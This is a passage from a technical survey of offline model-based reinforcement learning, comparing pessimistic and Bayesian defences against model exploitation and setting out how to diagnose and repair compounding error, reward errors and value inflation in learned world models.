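If the critic is a table, each update lowers the value of an action by $\alpha(\pi/\pi_\beta-1)$, where $\pi$ is the actor's probability of choosing the action and $\pi_\beta$ is the action's share of the recordings in that state. Suppose action A makes up 90% of the recordings in a state and action B 10%, while the actor chooses each half the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value of A rises by 0.04 and the value of B falls by 0.40. Averaged over the actor's choices, the value falls by 0.18.

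Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, at every recorded state this average is no higher than the true value. The individual values may still be too high, as the example shows for A. The basic proof also assumes that the critic can represent every value exactly and that the recordings contain every action in every recorded state. If an action is missing, $\pi_\beta$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the critic is a table, the loss would push the missing action's value down without limit.

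CQL trains only on recorded states, so it does not deal with states that a transition model invents. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extend it to imagined rollouts. Let $\rho$ be the share of imagined pairs that are $(s,a)$ and $d$ its share of recorded pairs. The critic trains on a mixture in which a fraction $f$ of the data is real. In the simplest case, where all the imagined data come from the current actor, each update gives

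$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\text{target}-\beta\,\frac{\rho-d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,\rho}$$

Each update lowers the value estimate of a pair that appears only in imagined rollouts by $\beta/(1-f)$ and raises the estimate of a pair that appears only in the recordings by $\beta/f$. With $f=0.5$, both amounts are $2\beta$. The reduction stays finite, but it is the same for every pair missing from the recordings, whether the model predicts its outcome well or badly.

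COMBO guarantees that the critic's average value at the starting states is no higher than the true value if $\beta$ is large enough. The required $\beta$ depends on the model's error and the amount of data. COMBO does not need an error estimate for each state-action pair, but choosing a safe $\beta$ still requires some knowledge of how wrong the model is.

Yu and colleagues gave a practical reason for avoiding such estimates. On the jumping and angled-running tasks, they compared MOPO's uncertainty with the model's actual error and found that it predicted the error poorly. These are the results on tasks that require new behaviour:

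| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah has to jump | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot has to run at an angle | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm has to close a door | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

COMBO also works with latent states. Trained only on expert data, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts at opening a door with a robot arm using camera images. LOMPO, an earlier offline method with a latent model, never succeeded with the same data, but both methods reached 100% when the data also included less skilled behaviour.

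The rankings of these methods change between comparisons, however. MOPO averaged 36.6 over 12 D4RL datasets in its original results, compared with 66.8 for COMBO. A later comparison by Ni and colleagues lists MOPO at 70.3 and COMBO still at 66.8.

### The case against pessimism

These four defences are pessimistic because they treat unknown pairs as bad or forbid them. This hurts performance when the recorded behaviour is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings on two robot tasks and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data grew.

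In Ni and colleagues' example, an agent has 100 plays on two slot machines, but the recordings cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty always plays A and wins about 50 times. An agent that tries machine B ten times first wins about 46 times in total if B pays out 10% of the time and the agent then switches to A. If B pays out 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, it wins about 90 times.

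NEUBAY replaces the penalty with an average over possible environments. It trains an ensemble of 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses the same model throughout, so what the actor learns in the early steps is useful later. The actor has a memory of the whole episode and can learn to test an uncertain action, see the result and adapt. The approach is Bayesian because it maximises the expected return over a distribution of models rather than the return under the worst one.

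Without a penalty, NEUBAY relies on long rollouts to keep the critic's values in check. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. Besides the stopping threshold on ensemble disagreement, layer normalization helps to control compounding error, because it limits how far a prediction can move in one step. If $k$ is the number of features in the last hidden layer and $W$ contains the output weights, then the average prediction after $H$ steps satisfies

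$$\|\hat s_H-s_0\|\le H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$$

The distance between the predicted state and the starting state can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of steps. This bound keeps predictions from becoming huge but does not make them accurate.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and grouped the results by the quality of the data:

| Data | Datasets | Datasets where NEUBAY was among the best |
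|---|---:|---:|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It set a new best average score on seven datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. The best conservative method had a higher average in all four benchmark groups. The difference was small on the D4RL robots (83.6 against 80.1) and large on the mazes (64.9 against 28.8).

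Adaptation during the episode may explain less of NEUBAY's success than the slot machines suggest. Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its average score only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks, and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on another set of robot tasks. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where removing it lowered the average over the four tasks with any success from 43.2 to 1.3.

### What defenders of pessimism can reply

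The results are stronger evidence against heavy penalties than against pessimism in general. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.2 to NEUBAY, its average score on the D4RL robot tasks was 80.4, about the same as without a penalty. With a weight of 5, the average fell to 57.4. On one narrow hopper dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But penalties made the maze results much worse, and the best weight varied between datasets.

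Pessimists can also object to averaging over good and bad outcomes. An agent that tries machine B loses a few plays, but a robot that tries an unsafe movement may be too damaged to use what it learns. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for training robot controllers.

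The Bayesian approach also makes a demanding assumption, that the ensemble includes models close to the real environment. If every model predicts that a dropped cup will hang in the air, the actor has no incentive to test whether it falls. MOPO and MOReL would miss this error too, because they rely on the same kind of ensemble. CQL and BCQ depend less on such an ensemble because they are based on which actions the recordings contain.

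### Choosing settings from fixed data

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by running the trained agents in the real environment, as is common in this field. Someone with only recorded data can't do this, so they may get lower scores than the published ones with the same method.

One alternative is to measure how far the uncertainty estimate falls short:

1. Withhold whole regions of states and actions, as in the coverage tests, and train on the rest.
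2. For each withheld pair, compute the reward error plus $\gamma$ times the difference between the critic's values for the predicted and recorded next states. Divide the size of this error by $u$.
3. Use a high percentile of these ratios, such as the 95th, as a starting value for $\lambda$.
4. Train actors with half this weight, the full weight and twice the weight.

In the worked example with a true reward of 0.2, the ratio for the uncovered action is $1.3/0.8=1.625$. With this weight, the action scores $1.5-1.3=0.2$, its true reward. The procedure assumes that errors in the withheld regions resemble those in the real gaps, and it inherits any errors in the critic.

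The candidates then have to be compared without a real trial. COMBO's rule uses the difference between the critic's average values for imagined and recorded pairs:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{imagined}}[Q]-\mathbb E_{\text{recorded}}[Q]$$

Yu and colleagues compare a short list of settings and choose the one with the lowest difference, because a low value suggests that the critic does not overrate unfamiliar pairs. A larger $\beta$ lowers this difference by design, so choosing from a long list could produce a needlessly cautious agent.

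Candidates can also be compared by their return in MOReL's pessimistic model. Kidambi and colleagues plotted this return next to the real return during training. The two rose together, and the pessimistic return never went far above the real one. All candidates should be tested in the same pessimistic model, with the same threshold and $\kappa$, because a looser threshold would raise a candidate's score without improving its behaviour. It is also better to build this model from networks that were not used to train the actors, because an actor may have learned to exploit the networks it trained on. Ni and colleagues suggest a similar check under the learned ensemble for future work.

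### Matching the defence to the data

The recommendations below are based mostly on work with simulated robots, so they are starting points. "Low" means a failed attempt wastes little more than time, and "high" means it could injure someone or destroy equipment.

| Data | Cost of failure | Defence to try first |
|---|---|---|
| New data possible | Low | Try the uncovered pairs that could change the actor's choice |
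| New data possible | High | Restrict actions, and test new ones only under safe conditions |
| Fixed, mostly poor behaviour | Low | Long rollouts with a large ensemble and memory, and little or no penalty |
| Fixed, mostly poor behaviour | High | MOReL with a strict threshold; collect better recordings if the result is too weak |
| Fixed, mixed quality and moderate coverage | Low | NEUBAY, or MOPO with a light penalty |
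| Fixed, mixed quality and moderate coverage | High | MOReL, or MOPO with a weight based on withheld regions |
| Fixed, good behaviour but narrow coverage | Low | COMBO or CQL |
| Fixed, good behaviour but narrow coverage | High | BCQ with small adjustments, or plain imitation |
| Fixed, recorded for a different task | Low | COMBO, with MOPO for comparison |
| Fixed, recorded for a different task | High | No deployment until recordings of the new task exist |

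## When the failures occur together or hide one another

The defences so far address compounding error, reward hacking and support extrapolation separately. One could object that they are a single problem, in which the actor optimises against an imperfect predictor and ends up wherever the predictions are too optimistic. If so, it would hardly matter whether the error is in the transition model, the reward head or the critic, and the remedy would always be a better predictor or less optimisation.

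### One failure or three?

Much of this objection is correct, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes it. The earlier definitions of an exploitable transition model and a hackable reward both describe a pair of policies whose ranking by predicted return is the reverse of their ranking by real return. The paper calls such a pair a value inversion, whichever component is wrong.

Inversions are almost impossible to avoid. The paper's main theorem covers policies with fixed action probabilities in each state. It applies to any set that contains some such policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. If each return is higher for some policies in the set than for others, and the two returns do not rank all the policies identically, then the set contains an inversion.

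The proof compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns. Suppose the actor can change two action probabilities by small amounts $x$ and $y$, and that this changes the real return by $x$ and the predicted return by $x+y$. A step with $x=-1$ and $y=2$, in some small unit, lowers the real return by 1 and raises the predicted return by 1. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they pointed the same way throughout a region, the two returns would rank all policies identically, which the theorem rules out. The ranking would extend beyond the region because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

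The theorem still applies when restricted to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies whose real return is within some tolerance of the best. In the second case, an inversion can lower the real return by no more than the tolerance. The actor may also never take the harmful step. In the example, the predicted return rises fastest when $x$ and $y$ grow equally, which also raises the real return. A small gradient step lowers the real return only where the gradients of the predicted and real returns are more than 90 degrees apart.

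Some measures work for every failure because the failures share a structure. Comparing the predicted ranking of several saved actors with their real ranking can reveal harm from any component, and stopping training early can limit that harm.

Fixing the reward does not always repair a reversal caused by a wrong transition model, even though, as explained earlier, some wrong reward function can reproduce any such reversal. The paper's proof constructs that reward function for the purpose. Suppose route A takes a robot to its goal and route B ends at a wall, but the model predicts that the robot can pass through the wall. The constructed reward is 1 at the wall and −1 at the goal, so B beats A by 2 under the true transitions. This reproduces the wrong ranking, but the constructed reward is unrelated to the agent's reward head, which may be perfectly accurate. Retraining the head would not correct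 the model's prediction about the wall.

The converse also fails. In the earlier example where the learned reward swaps the values of two actions, a policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second keep the same order under every transition model. Another example in the paper has two states, each with one correct action that earns 1. It compares a policy that is correct in both states, one that is correct in only one state and one that is correct in neither. Their order is the same under any transitions. A wrong reward could reverse that order, and better transition data would not change it.

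Reducing a reward error also affects the return differently from reducing a transition error, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. With a discount of 0.99, halving a reward error of 0.01 per step halves its largest possible effect on the return, from 1 to 0.5. Halving a transition error of 0.01 reduces its largest possible effect only from about 50 to 33. A method such as *RENEW*, which uses preferences to repair a model's transitions, leaves a faulty reward head unchanged.

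### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

It is easy to apply the wrong repair when one failure looks like another. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found such a case in Dreamer's transition model, in both the original version and the later one with discrete latent variables. They trained agents on four simulated tasks with camera images: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker run or hop. They did five training runs per task, each lasting a million environment steps.

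They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement between them as the measure of uncertainty. An extra decoder turned latent states into body positions, which made hardly any difference to the agents' performance. From each run they took 1,000 random starting states and generated rollouts of 50 steps. Two kinds of rollout are important here:

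- In a free rollout, the actor responds to imagined states and no observation corrects them, as in Dreamer's own training.
- In an observation-informed rollout, the model predicts only one step at a time, always from a latent state that includes the latest observation.

Berger and colleagues ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true positions and rewards. To compare positions, they picked for each run the ten familiar starts with the lowest disagreement and the ten unfamiliar starts with the highest, then generated ten rollouts from each.

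In free rollouts, the error in the body positions grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. Over the 1,000 random starts, the predicted rewards were systematically too high. Observation-informed rollouts predicted rewards accurately. Their position errors were small from familiar starts and, from unfamiliar starts, shrank as observations came in.

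Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor, a region of latent space that the imagined states move towards. The model has learned mostly from common states, so it tends to turn unusual states back into common ones. The networks agree about common states, and in these tasks common states also tend to earn high rewards. They also examined the ensemble used in Infoprop, which predicts measured positions and velocities. Its predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start, which made the problem visible. Infoprop's stopping rule depends on disagreement between the networks, so it would probably let a drifting Dreamer rollout continue.

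A small example shows how many tests such a rollout can pass. Let $x$ be how far a robot leans, with 0 for upright and 5 for lying on the ground. A fallen robot stays at 5. The data come mostly from upright robots, and the model reduces the lean by a fifth at every step, $\hat x'=0.8\hat x$. Suppose disagreement is a tenth of the lean and the true reward is $1-x/5$, which the reward head has learned exactly:

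| Step | Real lean | Imagined lean | Disagreement | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.64 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0 |

The robot has almost stood up in the model's predictions. The model also multiplies any difference between two states by 0.8, so errors shrink, which would normally be a good sign.

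The experiment contains the same mixture of good and bad results in each family of tests:

| Family | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Transition errors | Accurate one-step predictions from familiar starts | Position errors that grow over a free rollout |
| Reward errors | Accurate rewards when observations correct the latent state | Rewards that are too high on imagined states |
| Missing coverage | Low disagreement through most of a free rollout | High disagreement at unfamiliar starts |

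The main failure is compounding error, though from unfamiliar starts it may begin with support extrapolation. Splitting the return gap by changing the states first would attribute nearly all the excess reward to the transition model. The repair rule gives the same answer, since restarting from observations removes the error. Someone who looked only at the predicted rewards might diagnose reward hacking and retrain a reward head that was already accurate, while checking only the average disagreement would reveal nothing wrong. Berger and colleagues did not test the critic, but it would probably overvalue the last imagined state too, because that state looks better than the real one.

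The growing error and the uninformative disagreement are better established than the attractor. The evidence for the attractor is a two-dimensional map of latent states from the best run on each task, and Berger and colleagues treat it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They did not test whether disagreement becomes informative again when the attraction is removed. The unfamiliar starts were chosen for their high disagreement, so disagreement is likely to fall somewhat afterwards even without an attractor. That selection cannot explain why disagreement stayed low from the familiar starts while the error grew.

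It is less clear how much harm the effect does. The rollouts were about three times as long as DreamerV3's 16 steps, and nobody retrained an actor with the effect removed. All four tasks were simulated and had frequent rewards. If the data came mostly from poor behaviour, the same attraction might make predicted rewards too low. Other results are consistent with the effect, however. Disagreement was also close to useless in Kwon and colleagues' driving model, and most of Tian and colleagues' failing plans on Wall ended in familiar-looking states.

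### A refused action that earned ten points

In Dreamer's case the reward head was accurate but the states were wrong. In a text-adventure game, a model predicted a plausible event but gave it a false reward. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, had a language model play games repeatedly with a record of its earlier attempts in its input. They then trained a copy to make similar decisions without the record. Some versions of the method took training examples from simulated continuations of the game, in which the same network chose the actions and predicted the game's replies, using a different prompt for each.

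In the game *Detective*, the player tried to dance in a closet. The imagined reply rejected the action but raised the score by ten points. The model inferred that silly actions earn points, and its next action was to sing.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, recommend finding the first thing that went wrong and then following its effects. Here it was the reward:

1. The player tried an action that the game does not support. The recorded attempts probably contained few examples of it or none, so the prediction relied on support extrapolation.
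2. The reply correctly refused the action but paid ten points for it. A test of the predicted events alone would pass, while a comparison with the real score would fail immediately.
3. The next decision used the false reward as evidence. The mistake had now spread from the reward to the player's behaviour, and from there to every later situation in the rollout.

This is simpler than the reward hacking described earlier, because no training had pushed the player towards high predicted scores. The player reacted to a false score in its input. But decisions like these became training examples, so the copy could learn to dance and sing in closets.

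Gou and colleagues compared rollouts of different lengths. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column is an average over five games:

| Source of the training decisions | *Detective* | Five games |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 31.3 | 22.1 |
| Up to 100 decisions with imagined replies | 42.7 | – |
| Two decisions with one imagined reply between them | 71.8 | 40.1 |
| One decision without an imagined reply | 82.9 | 49.8 |
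| No training, but the record stays in the input | 90.8 | 54.8 |

Shorter rollouts worked much better in *Detective*, but even a rollout of two decisions can include the false ten points, since a single imagined reply is enough to produce them. A rule that a refused action cannot change the score would fix this more directly. It would not catch another error in the same game, where the imagined reply ended with a command to take a pistol. The model had included a player's command in the game's reply.

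These results do not show how much of the harm came from false rewards and how much from false events. Imagined replies sometimes helped. In the game *Acorncourt*, rollouts with one imagined reply led to a score of 53.6, compared with 34.9 without any. Gou and colleagues present the dancing example as an illustration and do not estimate how often such errors occur.

### An order for the repairs

When tests find several failures in one agent, it makes sense to repair values and coverage first, then the reward on real states, and finally the rollout length. This order is based on how the errors affect one another, because the experiments above did not compare repair orders.

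Wrong values come first because they can make every predicted return meaningless. In the most obvious cases, as on Walker2d medium-expert, the values exceed any total the rewards could reach. Sims and colleagues found that actors tend to head for states with inflated values, so this failure can quickly dominate training.

An inflated value may still come from the transition model. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) describes how a model can predict a state that the agent could never reach. The critic's value for that state is arbitrary, and bootstrapping carries it into the values of real states. Suppose the real next state is worth 10, but one time in ten the model predicts an impossible state to which the critic assigns 500. With no reward on this step and a discount of 0.99, the average target for the current state rises from 9.9 to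 58.4. If rewards elsewhere can be as high as 10, values of up to 1,000 are possible, so checking whether the values are possible given the rewards would not detect the error.

It therefore helps to check which states have the inflated values. If the states are possible but the critic has never trained on them, the critic needs more data, different starting states or a more cautious target. If they are impossible, a cautious critic limits the damage, but the transition model is still the source of the error. It helps to check the data's coverage at the same time, because the model cannot learn what happens after an action that the data never include, however the training loss is changed.

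The next test is of the reward head. It uses real states and does not involve the transition model, so drift cannot distort the result. A false reward also enters the critic's training targets. In the cup example, the critic's value approached 800 and the predicted return was the same at every rollout length, so adjusting the length first would have wasted time.

Rollout length comes last because the best length depends on how wrong the critic is. As Ni and colleagues explain, a longer rollout replaces part of the critic's estimate with predicted rewards, which are less biased if the model generalises well. Suppose the critic's value is too high by $E$, and drift makes the reward predicted at step $k$ too high by $0.02k$. With a discount of 0.99, the predicted return exceeds the true return by

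$$0.99^H E+\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}0.99^k\cdot0.02k$$

| Rollout length $H$ | Excess if the critic is 50 too high | Excess if the critic is 5 too high |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 48.6 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 70.6 | 54.1 |

Adding a step removes 1% of the critic's remaining error but adds one more drifted reward. This reduces the total error as long as $0.02H<0.01E$, or $H<E/2$, so the best length is about 25 steps before the critic is repaired and about 3 afterwards. Keeping 25 steps after the repair would leave almost twice as much error as the best length would.

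This order has one exception. If one-step predictions from familiar real states are already poor, the transition model needs repair before the rollout length is worth adjusting, because even the shortest rollout contains that error.

### When a repair exposes another failure

A repair can make an agent worse by removing something that was limiting a second failure. In the cup example, the reward head predicts 2.40 for raising the empty gripper and 1.92 for lifting the cup. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty of 0.60 for raising the empty gripper because it is unfamiliar. That action then scores 1.80, so the actor lifts the cup even though the reward head is wrong.

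Someone then improves coverage by adding recordings of the empty gripper until they make up one state in 200. The reward head's predictions change to 2.04 for the empty gripper and 1.88 for the cup. If the penalty falls to 0.10 because the training data now covers the gripper's movement, the empty gripper scores 1.94 and the actor stops lifting the cup, even though both networks are more accurate than before.

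The failure of penalised methods in a perfect model, described earlier, is similar. Sims and colleagues also tested MOPO with predictions that mixed the learned model's next states and rewards with the true ones in different proportions. On Walker2d medium-expert, MOPO failed when the predictions became more accurate, because this shrank the penalty that had limited the critic's errors.

One fix can also require several others. NEUBAY can omit an uncertainty penalty only because it uses long rollouts and limits their errors. Removing the penalty from an agent with short rollouts would leave the critic unprotected.

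For this reason, each repair needs both a test of the component that was changed and a measurement of the new actor's real return. If the reward head now passes its test but the return has not improved, the repair may still be necessary, because when either of two errors is enough to cause failure, the return improves only after both are fixed. Discarding the first repair because the return did not improve would make the second look useless too.

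Changing one component at a time keeps these results interpretable. The old and new versions should otherwise use the same data, training time and random seeds. If a repair lowers the return, it is worth repeating the earlier tests before undoing the repair, because the new actor may have reached a failure that the old one never did.

### Testing the new actor

Tests on the old actor cannot show which states the new one will reach. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) gives an example with a humanoid robot trained in a learned model. In one imagined rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box then jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an invisible force. A reward for holding the box could have been correct in both scenes, because the impossible part was how the box got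 there.

The researchers ran the exploiting policies in the real world and trained the model further on the results. The corrected model no longer showed the two impossible movements. Those rollouts belong in the fixed test set of earlier exploits, but they provide little evidence about other errors that a policy trained in the corrected model might find. A full cycle therefore involves retraining the actor in the corrected model, replaying its highest-scoring rollouts, and repeating the tests of values, coverage, reward and rollout error on the retrained actor's behaviour.

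The last step is a set of trials in the real environment with the actor's weights fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that better predictions or better-calibrated uncertainty do not prove that the resulting behaviour is safe. The starting situations should be chosen beforehand and include unusual ones, because the average over ordinary starts can hide a rare failure. It also helps to define success in advance, using a measure that was not used in training.

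A few trials can reveal a common failure but cannot rule out a rare one. If a robot succeeds in all of 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same level takes about 300 trials without a failure. Changing the actor afterwards requires new trials, because the old ones tested a different policy.
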